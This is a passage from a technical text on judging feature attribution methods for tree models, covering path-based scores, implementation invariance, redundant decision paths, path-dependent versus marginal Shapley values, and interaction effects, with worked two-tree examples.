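The reply justifies giving credit to the features that the model uses, but not the way path scores divide that credit. Fever and cough had identical roles in the first model, yet one received twice as much credit only because of how the tree was arranged. No fact about the data justifies that difference. The extra credit that path frequency gives to features with many small steps and to late boosted trees is still a bias, because it doesn't reflect the size of a feature's effect on the output. Path impurity can still assign large contributions in a forest whose predictions barely change.

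Correlation also distorts path value scores when a model uses both correlated features. Suppose a tree returns $x_1 + x_2$ for two yes/no features, each of which is 1 half the time, and the two agree in 90% of the training rows. For the case $(1,1)$, each feature adds exactly 1 to the output. A split on $x_1$ at the root raises the node value from 1 to 1.9, because most rows with $x_1 = 1$ also have $x_2 = 1$. The split on $x_2$ then raises it to 2. Path value therefore gives $x_1$ a score of 0.9 and $x_2$ a score of 0.1, and an explainer that correctly reported equal contributions would look wrong by this measure.

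## Why two trees that compute the same function get different path scores

If the tree that returns $x_1 + x_2$ split on $x_2$ first, it would return the same sum for every case, but path value would give the 0.9 to $x_2$ instead of $x_1$.

*Axiomatic Attribution for Deep Networks* (2017) proposed a requirement that rules this out. Two models are functionally equivalent if they return the same output for every input. An attribution method satisfies implementation invariance if it always gives functionally equivalent models the same attributions:

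$$f(x) = g(x)\ \text{for all } x \quad\Longrightarrow\quad \phi_i(f,x) = \phi_i(g,x)\ \text{for all } i \text{ and } x.$$

Models that compute the same function should get the same attributions, the argument goes, because attribution means dividing the credit for an output among the inputs, and that definition doesn't involve how the model computes the output. *Explaining Explanations* (2020) adds that attributions might otherwise reflect unimportant details of a model's structure. It criticizes a method for finding feature interactions that uses only the first layer of a neural network, since two networks can compute the same function with very different first layers.

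Only the model may differ in the comparison, as *Causal Integrated Gradients* (2026) stresses. KernelSHAP must use the same background data for both models, and LIME must use the same sampling settings and random seed. Requiring equal attributions for models that compute the same function is a choice. *A Rigorous Study of Integrated Gradients Method* (2022) adopts this requirement but notes that attribution methods could depend on the implementation instead.

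### One function, two trees

*On Marginal Feature Attributions of Tree-Based Models* (Filom, Miroshnikov and colleagues, 2023) uses a pair of small trees to show that path-dependent TreeSHAP violates implementation invariance. It notes in a footnote that Saabas's path value method does too. The paper doesn't include the Saabas scores, but they can be calculated from the parameters of the example.

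Both trees compute this function of two features between −1 and 1:

$$f(x_1,x_2) = \begin{cases} 2.03 & \text{if } x_2 < 0 \\ 1 & \text{if } x_1 < 0 \text{ and } x_2 > 0 \\ 2 & \text{if } x_1 > 0 \text{ and } x_2 > 0 \end{cases}$$

Tree 1 splits on $x_2$ first and tests $x_1$ only if $x_2$ is positive. Tree 2 splits on $x_1$ first and then tests $x_2$ in both branches. Both trees have an average output of 1.740.

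| Case | Share of cases | Output | Tree 1, path value: $x_1$, $x_2$ | Tree 2, path value: $x_1$, $x_2$ |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Both negative | 0.33 | 2.03 | 0, 0.290 | −0.174, 0.464 |
| $x_1$ positive, $x_2$ negative | 0.01 | 2.03 | 0, 0.290 | 0.261, 0.029 |
| $x_1$ negative, $x_2$ positive | 0.27 | 1 | −0.591, −0.149 | −0.174, −0.567 |
| Both positive | 0.39 | 2 | 0.409, −0.149 | 0.261, −0.001 |

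When $x_1$ is negative and $x_2$ is positive, both trees output 1. Tree 1 splits on $x_2$ first, which lowers the node value from 1.740 to 1.591, and then on $x_1$, which lowers it to 1. Tree 2 splits on $x_1$ first, which lowers the value from 1.740 to 1.567, and then on $x_2$, which lowers it to 1. So $x_1$ gets about four times as much credit as $x_2$ in tree 1 and less than a third as much in tree 2. The ranking also reverses under path impurity. With variance as the impurity, $x_1$ and $x_2$ get 0.242 and −0.039 in tree 1, and −0.060 and 0.263 in tree 2.

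Filom and colleagues conclude that training is almost equally likely to produce either tree. The training algorithm chooses the root split that leaves the least variance in the outcomes. Splitting on $x_2$ reduces the variance from 0.203 to 0.160, and splitting on $x_1$ reduces it only slightly more, to 0.158.

Which tree the algorithm produces depends on how much data there is, because $x_1$ is a slightly better root split. If the outcomes contain no noise and the algorithm chooses only between these two root splits, then by a normal approximation it would produce tree 1 about 45% of the time with 100 training rows, 35% with 1,000 and 11% with 10,000.

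Many algorithms would also skip the split in tree 2 that separates 2.03 from 2, since it barely reduces the variance. The two models' outputs would then differ by less than 0.03 in every case, but their path value scores would still rank the features in opposite orders whenever the output is 1.

### Splits that cannot change the output

When both features are negative, changing $x_1$ alone doesn't affect the output. Tree 1 doesn't test $x_1$ for such a case, so every path score gives it zero. Tree 2 does test it, so path frequency gives $x_1$ half the credit and path value gives it −0.174.

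Nonzero credit for $x_1$ can be reasonable here. Marginal Shapley values also give $x_1$ negative credit, because a negative $x_1$ lowers the expected output as long as $x_2$ is unknown. But it is hard to defend credit that appears or disappears depending on the order of the splits.

Izza, Ignatiev and Marques-Silva (2020), in *On Explaining Decision Trees*, investigated how often decision paths contain unnecessary tests. Let $F$ be the features that a path tests, $S_j$ the values of feature $j$ that the path allows, and $c$ the class it predicts. A set of features $Z \subseteq F$ is sufficient if

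$$x_j \in S_j \text{ for all } j \in Z \quad\Longrightarrow\quad \text{the tree predicts } c \text{ for } x.$$

The path is redundant if it has a sufficient set smaller than $F$. A simple example is a tree for "$x_1$ or $x_2$" that splits on $x_1$ first. A case with $x_1 = 0$ and $x_2 = 1$ goes through both tests, although $x_2 = 1$ alone guarantees the answer.

Better training can't always remove redundant tests from a path. *On Tackling Explanation Redundancy in Decision Trees* (Izza et al., 2022) proves this for the function that returns 1 if any of $m$ yes/no features is 1. Whichever feature a tree tests first, the output is 1 if that feature is 1. Otherwise, the tree must compute the same function on the remaining features. Every correct tree therefore has a path with $m-1$ zeros followed by a single 1. With ten features, path frequency on this path assigns 0.1 to the feature that guarantees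 the output and a total of 0.9 to the nine features that cannot change it.

To measure redundancy in practice, Izza and colleagues trained trees on 80 public datasets with two programs. Interpretable AI (IAI) searches for accurate trees, limited here to six levels, and Incremental Tree Induction (ITI) usually grows deeper ones. The table shows the averages and the results for four of the datasets. "Coverage" is the share of all possible combinations of feature values that follow a redundant path.

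| Dataset | IAI: redundant paths | IAI: coverage | ITI: redundant paths | ITI: coverage |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Average | 32.1% | 20.1% | 46.9% | 37.7% |
| adult | 33% | 25% | 75% | 91% |
| car | 86% | 89% | 65% | 41% |
| spambase | 37% | 12% | 76% | 98% |
| letter | 1% | 0% | 6% | 7% |

In most datasets, an average of 15% to 45% of the conditions on a redundant path were unnecessary. Trees designed to be small and readable also had redundant paths. In published examples of "optimal sparse" trees, Izza and colleagues found that 55% to 75% of the paths were redundant, including one that tests five features when two would be enough.

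These rates probably overstate the problem for attributions, which usually explain a probability or a score. Izza and colleagues count a test as unnecessary if the predicted *class* stays the same without it. In the loan tree, anyone with debts below 10 is predicted "no default" at any income, so income is redundant for a low-income borrower with low debts. But the predicted probability is 0.10 for that borrower and 0.25 for one with an income above 40, so income affects the number being explained. The coverage figures are also limited, because real cases are not spread evenly over all possible combinations.

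An evaluator could try to repair the reference by removing the redundant features, but a path can have several minimal sufficient sets, and a feature that is redundant given one set may be essential in another. The evaluator would then have to choose between the sets. In an ITI tree for the coil2000 dataset, one path of length ten had 39 of them, each with two to four features. Checking for redundancy is fast, averaging 0.06 seconds for an IAI tree and 0.29 seconds for an ITI tree.

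Adding redundant tests to a tree also leaves its predictions unchanged. Filom and colleagues point out that any tree can become an oblivious tree, in which all the nodes at one level test the same feature against the same threshold. The loan tree splits twice on income and once on debt. Its oblivious version applies all three tests to every borrower, so path frequency always gives income 0.67 and debt 0.33. In the original tree, borrowers with incomes above 40 had scores of 1.00 for income and 0.00 for debt.

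This affects real models, since the boosting library CatBoost builds oblivious trees by default. Every path through an oblivious tree tests the same features the same number of times. Path frequency therefore gives every case the same list of feature scores, even when averaged over all the trees, so it can't serve as a local reference for these models.

### Features off the path that matter

All three path scores give zero to features that the path does not test. Campbell, Roder and colleagues (2021) argue in *Exact Shapley Values for Local and Model-True Explanations of Decision Tree Ensembles* that this is correct. They propose a "local dummy player" property, under which a feature the model did not use for a case gets no credit for that case. They have in mind patients and loan applicants who want to know about their own predictions.

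The paper's example is a tree with outputs of −1 and 1 that splits on $x_1$ at the root, on $x_2$ in the left branch and on $x_3$ in the right branch. A case that goes left never reaches the test on $x_3$. Both variants of TreeSHAP can still give $x_3$ credit, because they estimate what the model would return if $x_1$ were unknown, and the case might then have gone right. This credit equals the share of training rows that end in the right branch's −1 leaf. If that leaf holds 20% of the rows, $x_3$ gets 0.20.

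TreeSHAP can give substantial credit to features that are not on an input's paths. Campbell and colleagues trained a forest of 10,000 trees to predict breast cancer outcomes from 12,770 gene measurements. Some features that appeared on none of a patient's paths received about as much credit as the average feature.

But a feature can matter to a prediction without being on the path. Izza and colleagues give an example with four binary features. If $x_1 = 1$, the tree returns $x_3$. If $x_1 = 0$, it returns 1 only when $x_2$ and $x_4$ are both 1. When all four features are 1, the path tests only $x_1$ and $x_3$. Changing $x_1$ alone leaves the output at 1, because $x_2$ and $x_4$ are both 1. Changing $x_1$ and $x_2$ together changes the output to 0. So $x_2$, which the path never tests, helps determine whether changing $x_1$ affects the output.

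A contrastive explanation, as Izza and colleagues define it, is a minimal set of features whose change could alter the prediction. The three here are $x_3$ alone, $x_1$ with $x_2$, and $x_1$ with $x_4$. A loan applicant who asks what would have to be different for the decision to change needs this kind of explanation, which can include features that are not on the path.

The pair of trees from Filom and colleagues also poses a problem for the local dummy player property. For a case with both features negative, $x_1$ is off the path in tree 1 and on the path in tree 2. In both trees, $x_1$ affects how much $x_2$ matters. If $x_2$ became positive, the output would fall by 1.03 with $x_1$ negative but only by 0.03 with $x_1$ positive. The property requires zero credit for $x_1$ in tree 1 and allows any amount in tree 2, even though the two trees compute the same function.

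### What a model-agnostic explainer can match

*On Gradient-like Explanation under a Black-box Setting* (2023) observes that explainers that use only a model's inputs and outputs automatically satisfy implementation invariance. With the same settings, LIME and KernelSHAP must therefore each return the same explanation for tree 1 as for tree 2.

For a case with output 1, the two path value references rank the two features in opposite orders by absolute size. An explanation whose rank correlation is 1 with one reference therefore has a rank correlation of −1 with the other. The average of the two correlations is 0 for every explanation that ranks one feature above the other, so it can't distinguish good explanations from bad ones.

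Distances have a similar limit. If $r_1$ and $r_2$ are the references from the two trees, the triangle inequality gives

$$\max\bigl(\|\phi - r_1\|,\ \|\phi - r_2\|\bigr) \;\ge\; \tfrac{1}{2}\,\|r_1 - r_2\| = 0.295$$

for any explanation $\phi$ that is the same for both trees. The references themselves have lengths of about 0.61 and 0.59. So on at least one tree, the explainer's error must be about half as large as the scores that it is supposed to reproduce.

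The two trees agree on the top feature in 72% of all cases. An explainer that always returns one tree's top feature is therefore right for the other tree in only 72% of cases, and no model-agnostic explainer can reach an average accuracy above 86% across the two trees.

Comparisons between explainers are unreliable for the same reason. Suppose that, for cases with output 1, one explainer ranks $x_1$ highest and another ranks $x_2$ highest. The first explainer scores better on tree 1, and the second scores better on tree 2. An evaluator who trained only one tree would report that one explainer is better, without knowing that a slightly different sample of training rows could have reversed the result.

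### Explaining the computation itself

A defender of path scores can reply that an explanation should describe the tree's actual computation. On this view, tree 1 and tree 2 should get different explanations because they reach the same answer by different steps. Rahnama and Bütepage take roughly this position when they argue that an accurate explainer of trees must credit the features on the path. They concede that their node-value scores may be a biased benchmark for model-agnostic explainers, which have no access to the nodes. Their alternative, path frequency, also depends on the arrangement of the splits.

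The computation does matter for some purposes. If $x_1$ is an expensive laboratory test, tree 2 needs it for every patient, while tree 1 needs it only for the 66% with a positive $x_2$. An engineer looking for a faulty threshold also has to know which splits a case went through. An implementation-invariant explanation can't provide this information, but the path can, without any scores.

Path value needs the average outputs of a tree's internal nodes to divide the credit, but the tree never uses them to make a prediction.

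Campbell and colleagues also follow the path and aim to describe what the model did, but they divide the total differently. Their method, Eject, follows a case down the tree until it reaches a split on an unknown feature, and returns that node's value. It then calculates Shapley values from these outputs. For a case with output 1 in tree 1, knowing only $x_1$ adds nothing, because the root tests $x_2$. With average outputs as node values, Eject gives $x_1$ −0.295 and $x_2$ −0.445, while path value gives −0.591 and −0.149. The two methods therefore rank the features' importance in opposite order, even though they use the same tree, path and node values.

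### What is left in an ensemble

With a single tree, a person can at least read the one path that an input follows. Two ensembles can compute the same function with different collections of trees, as well as with different orders of splits.

A boosted model can compute $x_1 + x_2$ with two trees of one split each, one for each feature. If each feature is 1 half the time, each tree's value rises from 0.5 to 1 for the case $(1,1)$, so path value gives each feature 0.5. The single tree with $x_1$ at the root gave them 0.9 and 0.1. Both models give the same output for every case, so the difference comes only from whether the splits are in one tree or two.

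Random forests reduce the problem by averaging over trees that arrange the features differently. Suppose half the trees in a forest are like tree 1 and half are like tree 2, as would happen if the algorithm picked the root feature at random. For a case with output 1, the average path value scores are close, at −0.382 for $x_1$ and −0.358 for $x_2$, whereas either tree alone gives one feature more than three times as much credit as the other.

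The amount of averaging depends on the training settings. If the algorithm always chooses the better feature and has 100,000 training rows, nearly every tree will be like tree 2, and the forest's scores will stay close to −0.174 and −0.567. Both forests make the same predictions, so the evaluator's reference depends on a setting that doesn't affect the model's output.

Theory about global importance is consistent with this. *Understanding Random Forests* (2014) proves that with infinitely many totally randomized trees, irrelevant features do not affect the mean decrease in impurity (MDI) of the other features. According to *Importance measures derived from random forests* (2021), this no longer holds when the algorithm does not choose splits completely at random.

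The distinction between features on and off the path also matters less in a large ensemble. If a feature has a 5% chance of being on the path in each of 500 independent trees, the chance that it is on none of the paths is less than one in 100 billion. The local dummy player property then excludes almost no features, unless the dataset has thousands of features, as the breast cancer data does.

Averaging does little to defend path scores. When it removes the effect of split order, the scores no longer describe the path through any particular tree, and otherwise they still depend on differences in split arrangement that don't affect the predictions.

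### Blaming the explainer or the reference

Rahnama recommended taking the reference from inside the explained model so that any error must come from the explainer. This argument works better for logistic regression than for trees. Two logistic regressions that return the same probability for every possible input must have the same weights, so their reference depends only on the function. A model-agnostic explainer could in principle recover that reference from inputs and outputs alone.

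Querying a tree cannot recover its path scores, because they depend on the order of its splits, which its outputs do not reveal. If LIME does badly against the path scores, the cause may be its sampling or a split order it could not detect. So even an evaluator who has computed the path scores correctly cannot tell from a bad result alone whether LIME is at fault.

The evaluator can estimate how much the path scores depend on tree structure by rewriting the model's trees with their splits in a different order, without changing any output, and computing the scores again. If the old and new scores have a correlation of 0.95, an explainer that reaches only 0.50 with each probably has a problem of its own. If they correlate at only 0.50, a similar result for the explainer is little evidence of its quality.

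Explainers that use the structure of the trees, such as treeinterpreter and path-dependent TreeSHAP, can give different attributions when the order of the splits changes. This gives them an advantage over LIME and KernelSHAP when attributions are compared with a path reference, regardless of how well any of them describes the model's behaviour.

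## Using Shapley values as the reference

One kind of Shapley value depends only on a model's outputs, so using it as the reference would remove that advantage. Shapley values also have the consistency property that path scores lack.

*Exactly Computing do-Shapley Values* (2026) explains that computing Shapley values exactly is generally feasible only when a model has some structure that an algorithm can exploit. Trees have such structure, and Lundberg and colleagues used it to compute what they call "optimal" explanations in polynomial time. For a tree ensemble, an evaluator can therefore use a reference that is backed by a uniqueness theorem and doesn't require random sampling of feature subsets.

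But the theorem applies only after someone has chosen $v(S)$, the model's expected output when only the features in $S$ are known. Different choices lead to different Shapley values. *Beyond Shapley Values* (2025) adds that even though these values satisfy the axioms, it remains ambiguous what they mean as measures of importance.

### Two ways to fill in missing features

Path-dependent Shapley values fill in missing features from the training counts stored in the tree. To find $v(S)$, start at the root. If the node tests a known feature, go to the child that the case enters. If it tests an unknown feature, follow both branches and average the results by their shares of the training rows:

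$$v(S;n) = \begin{cases} c_n & \text{if } n \text{ is a leaf with output } c_n \\ v(S;n_x) & \text{if } j_n \in S \\ \dfrac{N(n_L)}{N(n)}\,v(S;n_L) + \dfrac{N(n_R)}{N(n)}\,v(S;n_R) & \text{if } j_n \notin S \end{cases}$$

Here $j_n$ is the feature that node $n$ tests, $n_x$ is the child that the case enters, and $N$ counts training rows.

Marginal Shapley values use $m$ rows of background data instead. Each row $z^{(k)}$ supplies the missing values, the case supplies the known ones, and the model predicts for the combination:

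$$v(S) = \frac{1}{m}\sum_{k=1}^{m} f\bigl(x_S, z^{(k)}_{-S}\bigr).$$

This formula uses only the model's outputs, so two trees that compute the same function always get the same marginal values. The path-dependent recursion also depends on which feature the tree tests first. If the tree tests a known feature above an unknown one, the counts at the unknown feature's split cover only rows on the case's side of the known feature's split, so they reflect any correlation between the two features. If it tests the known feature below the unknown one, those counts don't depend on the known feature's value.

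Filom and colleagues note that the two definitions give the same values when the features are independent and the training data serve as the background. They also give the same values when each tree tests only one feature, even if the features are correlated. Otherwise they generally differ. The path-dependent variant was meant to estimate conditional Shapley values, but Filom and colleagues show that it can fail to approach either the conditional or the marginal values, however much training data there is.

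### The cost of exact values

With 100 features, the general Shapley formula covers about $10^{30}$ subsets. Trees avoid this because their outputs are sums over leaves. Muschalik, Fumagalli and colleagues, in *Beyond TreeSHAP*, write the path-dependent version leaf by leaf, which amounts to

$$v(S) = \sum_{\ell} c_\ell \prod_{j \in S} a_{j\ell}(x) \prod_{j \notin S} w_{j\ell}.$$

The factor $a_{j\ell}(x)$ is 1 if the case passes all the tests on feature $j$ on the way to leaf $\ell$, and 0 otherwise. The factor $w_{j\ell}$ is the product of the training shares of the branches taken at those tests. Both equal 1 for a feature that the leaf's path never tests, so each leaf involves only the few features on its path. *QuadraSHAP* (2026) avoids listing even the subsets of these features by turning each leaf's share of a Shapley value into the integral of a polynomial. For a path with six features,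 three evaluation points give this integral exactly.

For $T$ trees with $L$ leaves and depth $D$, explaining one case takes on the order of $TLD^2$ steps with the original path-dependent algorithm and $TLm$ steps with the marginal algorithm, where $m$ is the number of background rows. With 500 trees, 64 leaves and a depth of 6, the path-dependent algorithm takes about 1.2 million steps, and the marginal algorithm takes 6.4 million with the 200 background rows that Lundberg and colleagues used. Using fewer rows is faster but less accurate, since the variance of the error is inversely proportional to $m$.

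Newer algorithms have narrowed the gap. *From Decision Trees to Boolean Logic* (2025) describes PLTreeShap, which processes the background data once in advance, so the computation needed to explain $n$ cases grows with $m+n$ instead of $mn$. Even so, *Quadrature-TreeSHAP* (2026) reports that the path-dependent variant is still the most widely used because it is efficient. Faster algorithms can also lose precision. According to *TreeGrad-Ranker* (2026), the first version of one such algorithm, Linear TreeShap, was less numerically stable than its successor.

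### Shapley values for the two equivalent trees

The two trees from the previous section compute the same function but split on different features first. These are their Shapley values, calculated from the shares and outputs that Filom and colleagues chose:

| Case | Output | Path-dependent, tree 1: $x_1$, $x_2$ | Path-dependent, tree 2: $x_1$, $x_2$ | Marginal, both trees: $x_1$, $x_2$ |
|---|---|---|---|---|
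| Both negative | 2.03 | −0.195, 0.485 | −0.087, 0.377 | −0.195, 0.485 |
| $x_1$ positive, $x_2$ negative | 2.03 | 0.135, 0.155 | 0.130, 0.160 | 0.135, 0.155 |
| $x_1$ negative, $x_2$ positive | 1 | −0.490, −0.250 | −0.287, −0.453 | −0.395, −0.345 |
| Both positive | 2 | 0.340, −0.080 | 0.430, −0.170 | 0.435, −0.175 |

For the case with output 1, the path-dependent values rank $x_1$ first in tree 1 and $x_2$ first in tree 2. Such cases make up 27% of the data.

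With two features, the Shapley value of $x_1$ is

$$\phi_1 = \tfrac12\bigl[v(\{1\}) - v(\varnothing)\bigr] + \tfrac12\bigl[v(\{1,2\}) - v(\{2\})\bigr].$$

The expected output is 1.740 with nothing known and 1 with both features known, so only the two middle values can differ:

| Definition | Only $x_1$ known | Only $x_2$ known |
|---|---|---|
| Path-dependent, tree 1 | 1.350 | 1.591 |
| Path-dependent, tree 2 | 1.567 | 1.400 |
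| Marginal | 1.350 | 1.400 |
| Conditional on the signs | 1.567 | 1.591 |

In each tree, one number matches the marginal definition and the other matches the conditional one. When $x_2$ is known in tree 1, the path follows a branch whose counts reflect the correlation. When only $x_1$ is known, the counts at the root don't reflect what $x_1$ implies about $x_2$. In tree 2, the two features swap roles. An evaluator who uses path-dependent values therefore gets a mixture of the two definitions that depends on the tree's layout.

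### Impossible inputs and unused features

Marginal values avoid this problem, but they rely on combinations of feature values that may never occur. In the example, $x_2$ is negative in only 2.5% of the cases with a positive $x_1$. For a positive $x_1$, the marginal calculation still uses negative values of $x_2$ in 34% of its combinations, because $x_2$ is negative in 34% of all cases.

A leaf that very few training rows reach can therefore affect the explanations of ordinary cases. Suppose the leaf for a positive $x_1$ and a negative $x_2$, which holds 1% of the rows, returned 1 instead of 2.03. For a case with both features positive, the output would still be 2, but the marginal Shapley value of $x_1$ would fall from 0.435 to 0.265, and that of $x_2$ would rise from −0.175 to 0.005. If the Shapley values were instead computed by conditioning on the signs, the value of $x_1$ would barely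 change, from 0.335 to 0.327.

Conditional values have the opposite weakness, since they can credit features that the model never uses. They can also change with the exact feature values even when a case crosses none of the tree's thresholds. Filom and colleagues prove that marginal and path-dependent values stay constant in that situation. Computing conditional values also requires an estimate of how the features depend on each other, which can add error to the reference.

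Marginal values seem the better choice for testing faithfulness, since even the output on an unlikely input is a fact about the model. The choice may also matter less in practice than in the example. Campbell and colleagues found in their experiments that path-dependent and marginal values were much closer to each other than the path-dependent values were to those from their own method, Eject.

### Eject

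When Eject reaches a split on an unknown feature, it returns the value of that node. Because it never leaves the decision path, it avoids unlikely inputs and gives no credit to unused features.

A change in node value therefore counts only when all the features tested up to that point are known, and the Shapley formula divides it equally among them. In the tree that tests fever and then cough, fever gets all of the first increase of 20 and half of the next increase of 40, for a total of 40. Cough gets the remaining 20. The path value score gave fever 20 and cough 40, so Eject reverses the bias instead of removing it.

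Eject also depends on the form of the tree, as Filom and colleagues show with an example. For the case with output 1, Eject's values are −0.295 and −0.445 in tree 1, but −0.457 and −0.283 in tree 2. In both trees, Eject ranks the root feature first, while path-dependent Shapley values rank the other feature first.

These differences also appear in real models. Campbell and colleagues trained 100 boosted trees on health data from 500 people to predict ten-year survival. For several patients, TreeSHAP's values for age were roughly 50% larger than Eject's, and for one patient the two methods ranked different features as most important. Both methods return exact Shapley values, but for different choices of $v$.

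### Credit for a feature that cannot change the output

When both features are negative, $x_1$ has a marginal Shapley value of −0.195, although changing $x_1$ alone would not change the output. If $x_2$ is unknown, learning that $x_1$ is negative lowers the expected output from 1.740 to 1.350, a change of −0.390. If $x_2$ is already known to be negative, learning $x_1$ changes nothing. The Shapley value is the average of these two changes.

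Huang and Marques-Silva (2023), in *The Inadequacy of Shapley Values for Explainability*, regard such credit as an error. They call a feature relevant if it belongs to at least one minimal sufficient set for the prediction. Here the only such set is $\{x_2\}$, so $x_1$ is irrelevant and, on their view, should get zero.

To see how common the problem is, they computed exact Shapley values for all 65,536 functions of four yes/no features, treating every input as equally likely. On at least one input, an irrelevant feature had a nonzero value for 99.67% of the functions and ranked above a relevant one for 61.72%. Across all pairs of functions and inputs, the ranking error occurred about 10% of the time. *A Refutation of Shapley Values for Explainability* (2023) proves that this error can occur with any number of yes/no features.

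*Refutation of Shapley Values for XAI* (2023) looked for the same error in two published decision trees. It occurred for 151 of the 768 possible inputs to a medical tree and for 82 of the 486 possible inputs to a tree that classifies fruit as ripe or unripe. (Many of these inputs may be rare or impossible in practice.)

One input to the medical tree describes a patient over five years old from a rural area, with no vomiting and no petechiae (small spots of bleeding under the skin). The patient's age and area together guarantee the prediction, as do age and the absence of vomiting, so petechiae are irrelevant. Yet their absence has a Shapley value of −0.143, compared with only 0.045 for the absence of vomiting.

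A defender of Shapley values can reply that they measure what moves the expected value of the prediction, while minimal sufficient sets identify what guarantees the prediction. The negative number means that the absence of petechiae counted against the prediction but other features outweighed it, which a doctor might well want to know. The critics defend their definition of relevance by pointing to its long use in logic, but this does not show that every attribution has to follow it.

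This reply works less well when a decisive feature gets no credit. *The Explanation Game* (Marques-Silva, Huang and Létoffé, 2025) describes a family of models with two yes/no features, one of which returns 1 whenever $x_1 = 1$. When $x_1 = 0$, that model returns −0.5 if $x_2 = 0$ and 1.5 if $x_2 = 1$. For the case $(1,1)$, $x_1$ alone guarantees the output, and changing only $x_2$ has no effect. But the Shapley values are 0 for $x_1$ and 0.25 for $x_2$. Learning $x_1$ raises the expected output by 0.25 if $x_2$ is unknown and lowers it by 0.25 if $x_2$ is known, so the two effects cancel. An evaluator using this reference would penalize an explainer for crediting $x_1$, the feature that determined the output.

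The critics have changed their diagnosis. *Explainability is NOT a Game* (2023) called the use of Shapley values in explanation fundamentally flawed and suggested that some sets of features should not count. *Towards trustable SHAP scores* (2024) instead attributed the problem to the choice of $v$. Marques-Silva and colleagues now keep the Shapley formula but set $v(S)$ to 1 if the features in $S$ guarantee the output and to 0 otherwise. In their example, $x_1$ then gets 1 and $x_2$ gets 0. *Towards Rigorous Explainability by Feature Attribution* (Létoffé, Huang and Marques-Silva, 2026) still cites the standard use of Shapley values as a prime example of a provable lack of rigor.

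The new scores depend only on the function, so they are the same for the two equivalent trees. When both features are negative, $x_1$ gets 0 and $x_2$ gets 1. When the output is 1, each gets 1/2. But the scores do not show whether a feature raised or lowered the output, or by how much.

For numerical outputs, the Shapley values also depend on the tolerance, which is how close two outputs must be to count as the same. When both features are positive, the output is 2, but it would be 2.03 if $x_2$ were negative. If the evaluator treats 2 and 2.03 as different, each feature gets half of the credit. If it treats them as the same, $x_1$ alone guarantees the output and gets all of the credit. A slight change in the tolerance can therefore move half of the credit from one feature to the other.

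### Dividing the interaction

The disagreement over $x_1$ is largely about who should get the credit for an interaction. Laberge and colleagues make this precise by splitting a model into parts. With two features,

$$f(x) = f_0 + h_1(x_1) + h_2(x_2) + h_{12}(x_1,x_2),$$

where $f_0$ is the average output, $h_1$ and $h_2$ are the changes in expected output when only that feature is known, and $h_{12}$ is whatever remains. When both features are negative, this gives

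$$2.030 = 1.740 - 0.390 + 0.290 + 0.390.$$

The interaction of 0.390 exactly offsets the effect of $x_1$ alone. Laberge and colleagues show that three common explainers differ only in how they treat the interaction term. Partial dependence, the first in the table, averages the model's output with one feature held at its value.

| Explainer | Treatment of the interaction | $x_1$ | $x_2$ |
|---|---|---|---|
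| Partial dependence | Leaves it out | −0.390 | 0.290 |
| Marginal Shapley value | Divides it equally | −0.195 | 0.485 |
| Local permutation | Gives all of it to each feature | 0.000 | 0.680 |

Local permutation gives $x_1$ a score of zero, as Huang and Marques-Silva say it should, but its scores add up to 0.680, more than twice the 0.290 difference between the prediction and the average. Only the Shapley values add up to 0.290.

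For the case with output 1, the interaction is only −0.010 and the three explainers differ by at most 0.01, yet the path-dependent values of the two trees differ by about 0.20 for each feature. Interactions explain why explainers disagree when they fill in missing features in the same way, but not why path-dependent values differ from marginal ones, which also requires correlated features.

On real data, interactions can make importance methods disagree widely. Laberge and colleagues trained a random forest to predict hourly bicycle rentals, and one of the features was whether the day was a working day. Permutation importance ranked this feature second, Shapley values ranked it fourth, and partial dependence gave it no importance. The forest predicted peaks at rush hour on working days and in the afternoon on other days, so the feature mattered mainly through its interaction with the hour.

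Dividing the data into regions where the model has fewer interactions, and explaining each region separately, reduces disagreements between explainers. In tests with random forests and boosted trees on six datasets, this made the explainers agree more closely than dividing the data at random or with an ordinary regression tree. The drawback is that each prediction is then compared only with data from its own region. If that background contains only working days, "working day" has the same value in every row and gets a marginal Shapley value of zero.

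Another option is to report the interactions separately. Muschalik and colleagues compute them exactly for trees, among any number of features. In their housing example, latitude seemed to raise the predicted price of a home, but most of that effect came from the interaction between latitude and longitude, so the model was responding to the home's exact location.

### What a Shapley reference can test

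*Explainable AI for Trees* states in a caption that Saabas's path value scores approximate Shapley values better as the number of trees increases, "and so" are a better attribution method. Lundberg and colleagues give other arguments for Shapley values, but here they treat closeness to Shapley values as the definition of quality. Anyone who uses Shapley values as the reference for evaluating attributions makes the same assumption.

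KernelSHAP is designed to estimate marginal Shapley values and reaches them with enough samples. Local permutation measures something else, so it would not match them even with unlimited samples. If KernelSHAP comes closer to the reference values, this shows that the evaluator and KernelSHAP's designers chose the same definition of importance, not that KernelSHAP describes the model better.

Even a perfect KernelSHAP can fail if the reference uses a different $v$. For the case with output 1, the exact marginal values have a rank correlation of 1 with the path-dependent values in tree 1 and −1 with those in tree 2. Using Shapley's weights is also a convention. One alternative is Banzhaf values, which give equal weight to every subset of the other features, whereas Shapley values give equal weight to every order. Filom and colleagues also consider Banzhaf values suitable for tree ensembles.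 *Regression-adjusted Monte Carlo Estimators for Shapley Values and Probabilistic Values* (2025) gives an efficient way to compute a family of such values for trees.

A Shapley reference is useful when the explainer is designed to estimate the same quantity. An evaluator can run KernelSHAP on a tree ensemble, compute the exact marginal Shapley values with the same background rows and output scale, and attribute any difference to KernelSHAP's sampling. The evaluator can then measure how many samples KernelSHAP needs for a given accuracy.

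Huang and Marques-Silva ran a similar check on models with six to ten yes/no features. The SHAP package ranked the features in the same order as the exact values for only 3.53% of 3,200 inputs. For close to 30%, it put more than eight pairs of features in the wrong order. Ten features form 45 pairs, so eight wrong pairs correspond to a Kendall's $\tau$ of 0.64. The estimated rankings were therefore often far better than chance, even when they weren't exactly right.

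Some of those errors may come from the background data, which Huang and Marques-Silva sampled. In the two-tree example with output 1, the marginal values of the two features differ by only 0.05. If the evaluator draws 100 background rows at random, even an exact algorithm will rank the features in the wrong order about 28% of the time, by a normal approximation. With 1,000 rows, the figure is about 3%. The SHAP package's documentation recommends between 100 and 1,000 rows. Using the same rows for the explainer and the reference removes this error from the comparison, but the explanation that the user sees still contains it.

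Exact algorithms for trees can also help with other models. *Proxy-Based Approximation of Shapley and Banzhaf Interactions* (2026) fits a tree-based model to $v$ and computes exact values for that fitted model. Their accuracy for the original model depends on how well the trees reproduce $v$.

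## Testing explanations by changing feature values

Perturbation tests change the features that an explanation ranks highly and measure how much the model's output changes. They don't need a reference score. Because they use only the model's inputs and outputs, an explanation gets the same result on any two trees that compute the same function. But the evaluator must choose how many features to change and what values to give them, and for tree ensembles these choices can determine which explanation scores best.

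### Deleting features

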